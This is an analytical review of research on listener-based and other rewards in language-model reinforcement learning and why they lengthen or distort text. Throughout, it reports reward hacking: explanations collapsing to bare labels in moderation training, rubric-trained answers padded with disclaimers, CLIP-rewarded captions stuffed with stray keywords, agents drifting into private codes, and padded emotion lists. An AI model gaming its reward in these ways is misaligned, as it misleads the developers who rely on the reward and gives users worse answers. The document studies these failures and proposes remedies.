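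The comparison with a listener is also imperfect. The network that predicts the answer also writes the reasoning and sees the original problem, and training improves its predictions directly as well as through the reasoning. It can therefore learn to predict the answer without using the reasoning, whereas a frozen listener that sees only the speaker's message can't.

The probability reward barely changed the length of the reasoning on NuminaProof, but only because the models learned nothing from it there. The chance of producing a long proof word for word is close to zero whatever the reasoning, so every attempt received about the same reward. The stable length is therefore not evidence that the reward resists padding.

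### Other rewards for success

In content moderation, rewarding only success also shortened text sharply without a length penalty. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke a policy. The models explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the correct label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many responses became little more than "true" or "false".

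The researchers call this failure reward hacking, because the model learned to go straight to the label instead of applying the policy. The rate of factual errors in its explanations fell, but mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that could be wrong. The researchers then added a reward for explanations of a target length and another for reasoning that met a rubric. The F1 score, which combines the share of violations found with the share of accusations that were right, changed as follows.

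| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| With target length added | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With target length and rubric added | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The confidence intervals are wide, and those for the first and last rows overlap for both models. Still, the target length alone did not help the Qwen3 model, which suggests that the content of the explanations mattered more than their length. The experiment supports the claim that a reward for success need not lengthen text. It is weaker evidence about listeners, because no one had to learn anything from the explanation. If the listener had been a human moderator who needed to know why a post was removed, m would have been different and the bare label would have failed.

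In the image game of *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, a listener has to understand the speaker's description to identify the right image. The speaker earned 1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if not, with no penalty for length. Speakers trained with randomly chosen alternatives wrote 8.97 words on average. When the alternatives resembled the target, the average was between 9.56 and 10.33 words, depending on how resemblance was measured. Human captions averaged 10.79. The descriptions grew when the listener needed more detail, but they stayed well below the maximum of 20 tokens. However, the speakers also learned by imitating human captions, which could have kept the descriptions short whatever the reward.

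*How2Everything* (2026) provides a counterexample, in which capping the reward at 1 did not keep texts short. It used GRPO with a binary score to train models to write how-to instructions. Without a length term, Qwen3-4B wrote 130 tokens on average and Qwen3-8B wrote 149, against 97 in the reference instructions. The paper treats this as "verbosity hacking" and adds a length reward to prevent it. But the average scores were 54% and 67%, so both models were still well below the cap and it would not yet have restrained them. The longer instructions also scored higher than those from models trained with the length term, which scored 44% and 49%. Some of the extra text may have been useful, or it may have raised the score without improving the instructions.

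### Capping a preference reward

The limit of −log p comes from the logarithm of a probability and has nothing to do with listeners as such. A developer can give a preference reward the same ceiling. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes replacing the score r with

log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The raw Bradley–Terry score treats every improvement of a given size alike, while the transformed one gives diminishing returns and can't exceed 0. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm, as Li and colleagues did. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured the average length of its AlpacaEval responses. The win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning, with a language model as judge and a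 correction for length.

| Reward | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 899 | 50.0% |
| Raw score | 2,008 | 0.1% |
| Score clipped around its running mean | 3,096 | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 1,556 | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid | 1,207 | 70.8% |

The sigmoid prevented the collapse in quality and reduced the growth in length from 123% to 34%. Length still grew even though the training also included a length penalty. Clipping failed, perhaps because its limits followed the running mean, so rising scores could raise the upper limit. Saturation evidently helps a preference reward too, which weakens the claim that it is an advantage specific to listener rewards.

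Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit under GRPO than under PPO. They attribute the difference to PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are large. GRPO has no critic. It also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which probably matters too because this undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. The same problem affects a listener reward. If two texts raise the listener's probability to 0.95 and 0.96, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 in a group of two, just as it would for a large difference. Unless the method omits this division, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues' method does, the listener reward needs an utterance cost to favour the shorter text.

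The listener reward's remaining advantage is that it flattens earlier. A plain, complete answer that is as good as the reference response has a centred preference score of 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. Fu and colleagues centre the scores there so that the policy learns quickly at first. Under the log-sigmoid, the reward for such an answer can still rise by 0.693. If every 50 tokens of padding raise the score by 0.20, 500 tokens raise the reward by 0.57. If a listener gives the right content a probability of 0.95 after the same answer, its log-probability reward can rise by at most 0.051, however much text follows.

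Choosing a weaker reference response would move the plain answer onto the flat part of the curve. But the score would still combine content with length, so a long, poor answer might reach the flat part before a short, good one. Scores near the ceiling are also the least reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference for a response over the reference matched an outside judge's win rates well up to about 0.8 and poorly above that. With a listener reward, a developer can check the listener's answer against m to tell whether the reward has flattened because the listener understood the message. That check isn't available for requests with no definite m, such as a poem or open-ended advice, and a capped preference reward may be the best a developer can do there.

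## The case that listener rewards produce padding of their own

The upper limit on a listener reward discourages extra text only if a plain statement makes the listener nearly certain of the content. If the listener misses things, repetition can raise the reward. Adding keywords can raise it if the listener responds to isolated words, and adding facts can raise it if the speaker isn't given the question. Some of these mechanisms can produce much more text than others.

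### Repetition for a listener that misses things

Suppose a listener misses each mention of a fact with probability q, independently of the other mentions. It fails only if it misses all n of them, so its success is

1 − qⁿ

and the nth mention adds (1 − q) · qⁿ⁻¹. The table sets q at 0.3 and the cost at 0.02 per mention, which could be ten tokens at 0.002 each.

| Mentions | Listener's success | Gain from the last mention | Reward after cost |
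|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.210 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.063 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.019 | 0.912 |

The best speaker states the fact three times, because a fourth mention would add slightly less than the penalty for its length. Cutting that penalty to a tenth raises the best number of mentions only to five, since each mention adds 0.3 times as much as the one before. Noise of this kind therefore produces only a few repetitions, as long as length carries some penalty.

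The assumption of independence overstates the benefit of repetition. A frozen language model that misreads an unusual word once will probably misread it again, so repeating the sentence may achieve nothing, while a paraphrase is more likely to help. The reward then encourages restating a fact in different words, which a simple check for repeated phrases won't catch.

People also use words they don't seem to need. Judith Degen and colleagues argue in *When redundancy is useful* that this is rational when words are not perfectly reliable. In the earlier example of a big blue object, a big red one and a small blue one, "small" is enough to identify the last one, but people routinely say "small blue". In a study the paper cites, speakers added a redundant colour 79% of the time when size was sufficient, but a redundant size only 7% of the time when colour was sufficient.

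The listener in the earlier example treated words as either true or false. Degen and colleagues instead give each word a value between 0 and 1 for how well it fits an object. In their illustration, a size word has a value of 0.8 for an object it describes and 0.2 for one it doesn't. Colour words are less vague, so their values are 0.99 and 0.01. The value of a two-word description is the product of the two. The probability that the listener picks the target is then 0.48 after "small" and 0.50 after "small blue". The difference is slight, but a speaker who strongly favours informativeness (a weight of 30) and has no penalty for extra words says "small blue" 79% of the time.

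These probabilities match a listener that exponentiates the values before normalising them. The paper's own formula divides each value by their sum, which gives 0.67 and 0.80 and makes the extra word even more useful. With these probabilities and the earlier example's settings (a penalty of 0.1 per word and α at 10), the speaker would choose "small blue" 68% of the time. When the listener understood every word perfectly, the same speaker chose "small" 73% of the time.

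Degen and colleagues tested the model by pairing people online and having one describe a marked object in a chat box while the other clicked on the object they thought it was. In 2,076 descriptions, speakers added redundant colours much more often than redundant sizes, and did so more often when the objects varied more. A model with five fitted parameters reproduced the proportions in each condition almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. Its fitted penalty for an extra adjective was close to zero. Length did matter in another of their experiments, where speakers were less inclined to use a specific name when it was long, such as "chihuahua", than when it was short, such as "pug".

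A defender of listener rewards can reply that helpful repetition is not padding. Repetition that helps the training listener becomes padding only if the real reader is more reliable than that listener. A reader who misses one mention in a hundred gains 0.0099 from a second mention, which is less than its cost, so two of the three mentions in the example are padding for that reader. A reader who misses half of all mentions does best with five, so a speaker trained on the more reliable listener would repeat itself too little for that reader.

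The people in these experiments were more reliable than the model's literal listener, which Degen and colleagues call a "dummy component" of the theory, not a description of real listeners. People picked the wrong object less than 1% of the time. This suggests that many of the redundant colours were unnecessary for accuracy, but it doesn't show how people would have done without them, because the descriptions they read often included those colours. Redundancy can also affect speed, which a reward based only on accuracy doesn't measure. In studies that Degen and colleagues review, an extra word helped people find the object faster when it narrowed the search, and slowed them down in simple scenes where it was unexpected.

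### Keywords and the frozen listener

Consider a listener that ignores grammar altogether and decides between Tuesday and Thursday by counting words:

P(Thursday) = σ(number of "Thursday" − number of "Tuesday")

In the plain message, the budget meeting has moved "from Tuesday to Thursday". Each day appears once, and this listener's probability for Thursday is 0.5. The redundant version mentions each day twice, so the probability stays at 0.5. The keyword-stuffed version adds a second "Thursday", which raises the probability to 0.73. Its eight extra words increase the log-probability by 0.38, so they increase the net reward if the length penalty is below about 0.047 per word.

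The word "Thursday" would work just as well for this listener and is a twelfth as long as the plain message. With a length penalty of 0.02 per word, the best-scoring text is "Thursday" repeated four times. Tolerance for missing grammar therefore doesn't necessarily make text longer. If the KL penalty keeps the speaker close to ordinary prose, the likely result is a normal sentence with keywords added. A length penalty instead favors dropping words like "the" and "has", which use tokens without adding to the reward. The text could then get shorter and harder to read, which Lamparth and colleagues would call bias substitution.

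The word counter is an exaggerated example, because modern language models do take account of word order. The more general problem is that a listener learns to interpret text like its training data, and that training doesn't determine how it responds to very different text. If the listener is frozen, a string that fools it will keep fooling it. The speaker tries many strings during training, and those that earn a high reward become more probable whether or not they mean anything to a person.

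*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) shows how far this can go. Its speaker described one of three images of simple shapes, and its reward was the log-probability that a frozen listener gave to the right image. A listener guessing at random would be right 33% of the time. The paper compared a speaker restricted to the 15 tokens of the listener's training captions with one that could use the 51,000 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary.

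| Speaker's vocabulary | Success with training listener, new games | Success with held-out listeners, new games | Tokens also found in the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker communicated almost perfectly with its own listener but not at all with the others. Wang and colleagues traced this to the listener's overconfidence. It was highly confident about strings unlike anything it had seen, whereas an ideal listener would be unsure about them. They also note that speakers trained on such a listener often repeated words.

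Averaging many listeners makes the loophole harder to exploit, because listeners trained from different starting points and on different data tend to interpret nonsense differently. If a string made one of thirty listeners certain and left the rest guessing, the average probability would be only 0.36. Wang and colleagues closed the gap between the training and held-out listeners by using thirty listeners. About half of the speaker's tokens still didn't appear in the captions, so success with held-out listeners doesn't guarantee natural language.

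Nothing in that reward kept the speaker close to English, whereas a pretrained language model starts there and a KL penalty discourages it from drifting away. *Know your audience* (2022) gives a more reassuring result. It rewarded a speaker for the difference in accuracy between two frozen listeners, and the speaker's captions changed little in structure or meaning as it adapted to them. In one setting, however, the speaker at first added colour words that didn't necessarily fit the image, and both listeners became less accurate.

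### Private codes between speaker and listener

A listener trained along with the speaker could learn not to trust nonsense, but Stöpler and colleagues warn that joint training is likely to cause semantic drift, in which the pair's words lose their ordinary meanings.

The reward doesn't favour English. If the speaker starts to use "Tuesday" for Thursday and the listener adapts, they succeed as often as before. Five meanings and five messages can be paired in 120 ways, and all of them earn the maximum reward. Only the models' starting point and any penalty for moving away from it favour the pairing that people use. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* therefore compares a jointly trained listener with a frozen one that learned from human captions and is expected to limit drift.

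*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) measured the problem in a small game where the listener reconstructs an object from a message. The agents started at about 65% accuracy in both reconstruction and word use. Ordinary joint training improved both scores, but reconstruction ended up more accurate than word use, so the listener was reconstructing some objects from incorrect messages. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), agents played a translation game, and training on success alone made their token choices flatter and more repetitive. Adding a fluency reward reduced the drift somewhat but didn't preserve the meaning.

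A private code is all padding if padding means text that could be deleted without loss to a human reader. The code can still be short, so a token count might make it look concise.

### Facts included in case someone asks

Even a perfectly reliable listener can encourage long text if the speaker doesn't know the question. Suppose the listener will answer one question, and the chance that it concerns fact i is pᵢ. The fact takes tᵢ tokens to state. The listener answers correctly with probability s if the text contains the fact and g if it has to guess. Stating the fact changes the expected reward by

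pᵢ · (s − g) − c · tᵢ

The speaker should therefore include every fact for which the first term is larger than the second, however unlikely the question is.

Suppose there are 100 facts of 10 tokens each, ranked by how often they are asked about, and the chance that a question is about a given fact is proportional to 1/rank. The top fact is then the subject of 19% of questions and the bottom fact 0.19%. The listener is always right when the text contains the answer and guesses right 25% of the time when it doesn't. Stating the fact at rank i therefore raises the listener's chance of answering correctly by about 0.145/i.

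| Cost per token | What the speaker knows | Facts stated | Tokens | Listener's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chances only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.0005 | Chances only | 28 | 280 | 82% |
| 0.001 | Chances only | 14 | 140 | 72% |
| 0.005 | Chances only | 2 | 20 | 47% |
| 0.0005 | The question | 1 | 10 | 100% |

With no length penalty, the speaker includes all 100 facts. A penalty of 0.0005 per token subtracts 0.005 for each 10-token fact, so the speaker stops after the 28th, which is worth 0.0052. If the speaker knows the question, one fact is enough.

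Text length is much more sensitive to the length penalty here than under repetition. Doubling the penalty from 0.0005 to 0.001 halves the number of facts, because the value of the next fact falls only as 1/rank, whereas the value of another repetition falls by a constant factor. A penalty high enough to shorten the answer to 20 tokens leaves the listener right less than half the time.

The number of facts included also depends on how the developer chooses questions and measures success. If a program generates training questions by picking facts at random, each of the 100 facts has a 1% chance of being asked about and adds 0.0075 to the expected reward. That is enough to include all of them even with a penalty of 0.0005 per token, though real readers may be interested in only a few. If the original chances apply but the reward is log-probability instead of accuracy, the number included rises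 from 28 to 53, because raising the listener's probability from 0.25 to 1 adds log 4, or about 1.39, instead of 0.75.

Adding more possible questions doesn't always lengthen the text, though. With 1,000 facts and the same 1/rank rule, each fact is less likely to come up, and a speaker with a penalty of 0.0005 per token states only 20. With no penalty, it states all 1,000.

The earlier argument that listener rewards saturate therefore holds for each question but not for an open set of questions. Average success still cannot exceed 1, but without a length penalty the speaker is rewarded for writing more until it has covered everything someone might ask.

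Whether this counts as padding depends on the reader. Someone with one question needs 10 of the 280 tokens. In a leaflet for thousands of people with different questions, most of the 28 facts will be useful to someone. In a chat, the user usually states the question, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by showing the question to the speaker as well as the listener. Summaries are harder because the writer often can't know what the reader will want from them.

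### Growth in length under rubric rewards

Rubric rewards provide a test of the coverage mechanism on ordinary questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms" or "advises the user to consult a doctor". A grading model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = Σ wₖ · sₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. This has the same form as average success over hidden questions, with each criterion's share of the weight in place of the chance that someone asks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a sum of this kind lets criteria compensate for one another, so an answer that misses something critical can recover the loss by meeting several easier criteria.

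A grader has an easier task than a listener because it is given the criterion and checks whether the response meets it, while a listener has to find the answer to a question in the text. Still, both rewards increase when the text contains something on a list hidden from the speaker.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The policy saw only the question, and the grader saw the rubric. The reward had no length penalty. They also used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria requiring something to be present accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and those requiring the absence of a fault, such as a false statement, accounted for 8.6%.

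The table shows results from the medical run that used the stronger of two graders. Three other models rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Presence criteria met | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence criteria met | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
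| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers became nearly three times as long and improved only in completeness. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The absence criteria had too little weight to prevent this. Meeting more presence criteria added about 0.13 to the reward, while failing every absence criterion that the original model had met would have subtracted only about 0.04.

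The share of criteria met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. It rose by only 12.5 points for criteria that required a specific factual statement. The coverage formula roughly predicts this pattern, since a standard warning takes few tokens and is likely to appear on many medical rubrics.

Another result suggests that much of the difficulty came from the model not seeing the grading criteria. On medical questions, the reference judges gave the original model 0.25 out of 1. The same model scored 0.75 without any training when Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in its prompt, while the run trained with the weaker grader never got above 0.38 without them. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how long the answers were when the model could see the criteria, so it isn't clear whether seeing them also made the answers shorter.

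Grading mistakes seem to have made answers grow even longer. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. Science answers grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times their original length. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training grader accepted a criterion and all three reference judges rejected it. In 33% of these cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only one part of a requirement with several parts. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim, which is close to keyword stuffing. In 18%, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never stated.

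The link between presence criteria and length is only a correlation. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.525, while for absence criteria the correlation was practically zero. But the answers came from eight stages of the same training run, so anything else that increased during training would also correlate with length. There was only one run for each combination of subject and grader, and no run gave the presence criteria less weight. The quality ratings also deserve some caution, because the judges were told to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer.

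The coverage mechanism is still a plausible explanation, and it helps show what proposed remedies can achieve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit only by meeting all of those in a group. Meeting easy criteria then can't make up for missing a critical one in the same group, but the speaker still has a reason to cover every group. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as catering to the training judge's preferences. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes its method as randomly removing some criteria at every training step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This may make a particular grader's quirks harder to exploit, but it does little about coverage. If the criteria have equal weights and an equal chance of removal, each one is worth the same on average as before.

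## Repetition and keyword stuffing in speaker-listener experiments

Training on rubrics mainly tests the coverage mechanism. Experiments in which a second network has to recover the content are better tests of repetition and keyword stuffing. In the simplest experiment, two networks with no prior knowledge of language invented a code in which almost every message was the maximum length allowed, even though they got no reward for length itself.

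### A code thirteen times longer than necessary

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker and a listener to communicate 1,000 arbitrary inputs, like item numbers in a catalogue. The input frequencies followed a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages, with the most common input coming up 13% of the time and the input at rank r coming up 1/r as often. The speaker could write up to 30 symbols, including an end-of-message symbol. After reading the whole message, the listener assigned a probability to each input.

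Both networks were LSTMs, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state at each step. They started with random parameters and learned together. The reward was the log-probability that the listener gave to the exact input, with no penalty for message length. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed only the runs in which the listener recovered more than 99% of the inputs. The table gives mean message lengths, weighted by how often each input came up.

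| Code | 5-symbol alphabet | 10 symbols | 40 symbols | 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 3.55 | 2.82 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Random typing | 7.56 | 11.27 | 21.30 | 29.67 |
| Trained networks | 26.98 | 26.73 | 29.40 | 29.98 |

With 40 symbols, one of which ends the message, there are 39 possible messages of length two and 1,521 of length three, so no input needs more than three symbols. The networks used 29.40 symbols on average. By the same weighting, the 1,000 most common English words average 3.68 letters. In human languages, common words tend to be shorter than rare ones (Zipf's law of abbreviation). But the networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages, except with the largest alphabet, where nearly all messages were the maximum length.

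The messages in these runs stayed long even though the reward was close to its maximum. This fits the saturation argument, because a reward without an utterance cost can stop padding from growing but does not favor removing it.

### Why the listener favoured long messages

Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before training to find out where the length came from. Untrained speakers chose every symbol with equal probability, including the one that ends the message, so they had no initial preference for length. With the 40-symbol alphabet, random typing also produces long messages, because the end symbol comes up on average once in 40 tries. The five-symbol alphabet gives clearer evidence that training lengthened the messages, because random typing averages 7.56 symbols there and training raised the average to 26.98.

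To study the listener, they fed messages to 50 untrained networks and measured how far apart the resulting internal states were. Messages from trained speakers generally produced states further apart than the shortest code, random typing or human words did. The listener can distinguish such states more easily, so a speaker learning by trial and error is likely to earn reward sooner with these messages. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the codes also differed in which symbols they used and how often they repeated them.

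The trained speakers repeated symbols heavily. One message in the five-symbol alphabet began with a 3, three 4s and a long run of 1s. In more than 97.5% of runs with a maximum message length of 30, the ten most common symbols followed themselves more often than expected from their overall frequencies. Repetition also increased when Chaabouni and colleagues raised the maximum length.

The channel delivered every symbol intact, so the repetition was not making up for lost symbols. The only randomness in the messages came from the speaker, which sampled its symbols during training and received a bonus for varied choices. Some of the repetition may have helped the listener understand messages despite those random choices.

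A length penalty of 0.5 per symbol cut the mean message length from 29.40 to 7.22 with the 40-symbol alphabet, and common inputs now got shorter messages. But training was slower and fewer runs succeeded. With the 1,000-symbol alphabet, a penalty of 1 brought messages close to the shortest possible code, but at higher penalties the networks didn't learn to communicate.

Communication could still have increased the net reward at those higher penalties. A listener using only the frequency of each input assigns the correct one an average log-probability of about −5.2, so perfect communication would add 5.2 nats per message. The shortest code in the 1,000-symbol alphabet needs an average of 0.86 symbols beyond the end symbol. At a penalty of 3 per symbol, those extra symbols would reduce the reward by about 2.6, half the gain from perfect communication.

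The difficulty probably lies early in training, when the listener understands nothing. The speaker can then do best by ending the message immediately, which leaves the listener nothing to learn from. A pretrained listener would avoid this problem because it already understands ordinary sentences.

### Which symbols the listener used

In a follow-up with the 40-symbol alphabet, *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) replaced one symbol at a time with a random one and checked whether the listener's answer changed. Messages averaged 29.6 symbols, but only 3.33 of them affected the answer, and those were at the very end. The test can't distinguish meaningless symbols from redundant ones, because if two symbols convey the same thing, replacing either one may not change the answer, although replacing both would.

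Long messages seem to have helped the networks learn, even though the listener later ignored most of each message. In the runs that Rita and colleagues plotted, accuracy became high only after the speaker began writing messages of more than about 25 symbols.

Rita and colleagues then changed both networks. The "lazy" speaker was penalized for length. The penalty per symbol rose with accuracy, from about 0.001 at 90% to 0.06 at 99%, which let the networks explore long messages first and shorten them later. The "impatient" listener guessed the input after every symbol, and training used the average log-probability across all its guesses. They also tried each change separately. In this table, every input counts equally.

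| Speaker and listener | Mean message length |
|---|---|
| Both standard | 29.6 |
| Lazy speaker only | Close to 30 |
| Impatient listener only | About 20 |
| Both changed | 5.49 |
| Words in four human languages | 5.46 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.96 |

The penalty had little effect without an impatient listener because the useful symbols came at the end of the message. Shortening the message removed those symbols and lowered accuracy, which almost eliminated the penalty. A constant penalty did shorten messages for a standard listener in the earlier experiments, so the failure is specific to penalties that weaken when accuracy drops.

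The listener's impatience encouraged the speaker to put useful symbols first, but averaging the score over all the listener's guesses also rewards padding. Suppose the listener gives the correct input a log-probability of −4 after the first symbol, −1 after the second and 0 from then on. A three-symbol message averages −1.67. Adding 17 meaningless symbols at the end raises the average to −0.25, because the listener makes 17 more correct guesses. Even with a penalty of 0.1 per symbol, the highest-scoring message has seven symbols, though the listener needs only three.

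This may explain why the impatient listener alone still led to messages of about 20 symbols. It also fits the finding that when both networks were changed, the remaining uninformative symbols came at the end of messages. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them would remove the incentive, since guesses made with certainty would add zero.

Real noise also makes messages more redundant. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital and Sardinha (2025) added noise to the messages and inputs in the same kind of game. The agents added redundancy, which helped them keep succeeding, as expected if a listener misses some mentions of a fact. The resulting codes worked with or without noise and generalised as well as codes from simpler, noise-free games.

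### From invented codes to English

These results may not transfer directly to pretrained language models. Chaabouni and colleagues left open whether transformers, the network design behind today's large language models, behave the same way. Their speaker also lacked the pretraining and KL penalty that can keep a language model's output close to ordinary text. And a frozen listener that already understands English doesn't need long messages to help it learn.

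But a speaker that starts with English can still drift into repetition. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, a speaker first learned to write captions for cartoon scenes, then trained with a listener that chose between two images. Without a KL penalty, one of its messages became "it is camping" followed by more repetitions of "camping". A separate language model gave the speaker's messages a log-probability of −442, compared with about −9 for the original captions. With the penalty, the figure was about −12.

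Without the penalty, the speaker succeeded 82% of the time with its own listener but only 62% with people, where guessing would give 50%. With the penalty, it succeeded 79% of the time with its own listener and 69% with people. The penalty prevented most of the damage to fluency and made the messages more useful to people, though it slightly reduced the speaker's success with its own listener. The speaker was a small captioning model, but its repetition is more relevant to language-model training than an invented code is.

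### Keyword stuffing in image captions

Captioning provides a direct example of keyword stuffing. CLIP is a model trained on images and text from the web. It converts an image and a caption into two vectors and measures how closely they match. Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, trained a captioner with the reward

2.5 · max(cos(image, caption), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. CLIP acts much like a frozen listener here, except that it rates the match with one image instead of choosing among several. The reward has a fixed maximum of 2.5 and no length penalty.

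One of the resulting captions described planes outside an airport window and ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Another described cyclists near a restaurant and ended "motion stance p". Both stop partway through a word, as if cut off by a length limit. Each is 20 words long, counting the broken words, while a captioner trained to match human captions used ten words for each image. Cho and colleagues attribute the bad grammar to CLIP's training, which matched text to images without teaching the model which word sequences are normal.

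As a remedy, they taught CLIP's text network to recognise bad grammar. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, then trained a small added network to distinguish the damaged captions from the originals. The reward then included that network's estimate of the probability that a caption was grammatical, alongside twice the CLIP score.

The table compares these rewards with CIDEr, an older measure of word overlap with human captions. Retrieval is the percentage of captions for which a search model ranked the right image first. The last two columns show how many of the human annotators' words for backgrounds and for relations between objects also appeared in the captions.

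| Training reward | Retrieval | CIDEr score | Background words | Relation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 20.9% | 124.9 | 13.1% | 22.4% |
| CLIP | 42.5% | 11.2 | 20.8% | 24.9% |
| CLIP with grammar | 35.8% | 71.0 | 21.8% | 27.5% |

Human captions scored 29.5% on retrieval, much lower than the ungrammatical captions. But the search model used to measure retrieval was also a version of CLIP, so it could share the training reward's weaknesses. The grammar reward lowered retrieval by 6.7 points and the recall of object words from 26.4% to 25.5%, but it slightly increased the recall of useful words about backgrounds and relations. This suggests that some of the ungrammatical captions' advantage in retrieval came from text that CLIP responds to but people don't need.

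The grammar reward removed the repetition and stray words from the two examples, which shrank to 10 and 15 words. The first became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". In a comparison using 50 images, people preferred the corrected captions 51% of the time and captions from a model trained on CIDEr 31% of the time. The comparison didn't include the ungrammatical captions, so it doesn't show how much the grammar reward helped readers.

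A grammar check is also limited because it can reject "motion position area" but not a well-formed sentence that is irrelevant to the question. It would at least discourage the opposite problem, in which a length penalty leads a speaker to drop function words that a question-answering listener doesn't need.

### Long lists of emotion words

A related failure occurred with a reward that didn't use a listener. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model that watches a video and lists the emotions a person shows. The reward compared the list with labels written by people. The model began producing long lists of redundant emotion words.

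The reason is that the scoring rule first treats synonyms as the same word, then groups related words using emotion wheels, which are charts that arrange emotions in families. It calculates the F1 score from these groups, counting each group once.

Suppose the correct labels are "happy" and "surprised". The answer "happy" names one of the two correct groups and no wrong ones, so its F1 score is 0.67. Adding synonyms such as "joyful" and "cheerful" leaves the score unchanged if the rule groups them with "happy". Adding "surprised" raises it to 1, while adding a word from a wrong group lowers it to 0.5. Guessing one more group therefore raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above one in three.

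The long lists contributed little to the final score. Without a length penalty, reinforcement learning raised the score from 62.52 to 68.39. Lian and colleagues then tried three penalties that multiplied the reward by a factor below 1 when the model gave more labels than people did. If people gave three labels and the model gave six, the factors were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three penalties prevented overlong lists, and the scores were 67.44, 67.79 and 68.05 respectively.

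With the mildest penalty, the model kept almost all of its improvement without the long lists. The harshest penalty caused what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation. The mildest penalty also has a flaw. It divides the logarithm of the number of human labels by the logarithm of the number of predicted labels, so if people gave only one label, the numerator is zero and any longer list earns nothing.

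*AffectGPT-R1* also removed the KL penalty because it limited performance, so the model's list length could drift more easily from its original value. When *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the penalty comparison, the three-run averages differed by only a few tenths of a point, so the ranking of the penalties is uncertain.

This reward is label-matching rather than listener-recovery, because no second model reads the list and infers the emotion from it. A listener might give the right emotion a lower probability if the list also contained conflicting ones. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to pad its output for a very small increase in reward if extra words aren't penalized, and this could also happen with a listener.

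### Success with the training listener and with people

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, the captioning paper that reported the "camping" messages, also tested speakers with a frozen listener trained on human captions chosen to distinguish the target image from the alternative. It compared two methods that changed the speaker's wording with two that left the caption model unchanged. In the latter two, called reranking, the caption model generated 20 candidates and the speaker learned which one to send.

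| Speaker | Success with frozen listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner with no reward training | 73% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on the reward, with KL penalty | 81% | 75% |
| Trained on captions and reward together | 80% | 68% |
| Reranker that scores captions directly | 93% | 86% |
| Reranker that predicts the listener's choice | 88% | 87% |

Fine-tuning raised success with the frozen listener by eight points but lowered it with people by three, compared with the original captions. The drop for people could be chance if it is based on 400 human judgements, the number collected for each speaker in the paper's other comparison. Reranking helped both the listener and people, probably because every candidate came from a model that still wrote ordinary captions. The two rerankers differed by five points with the training listener but only one with people, so the training score exaggerated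 the benefit of the first reranker.

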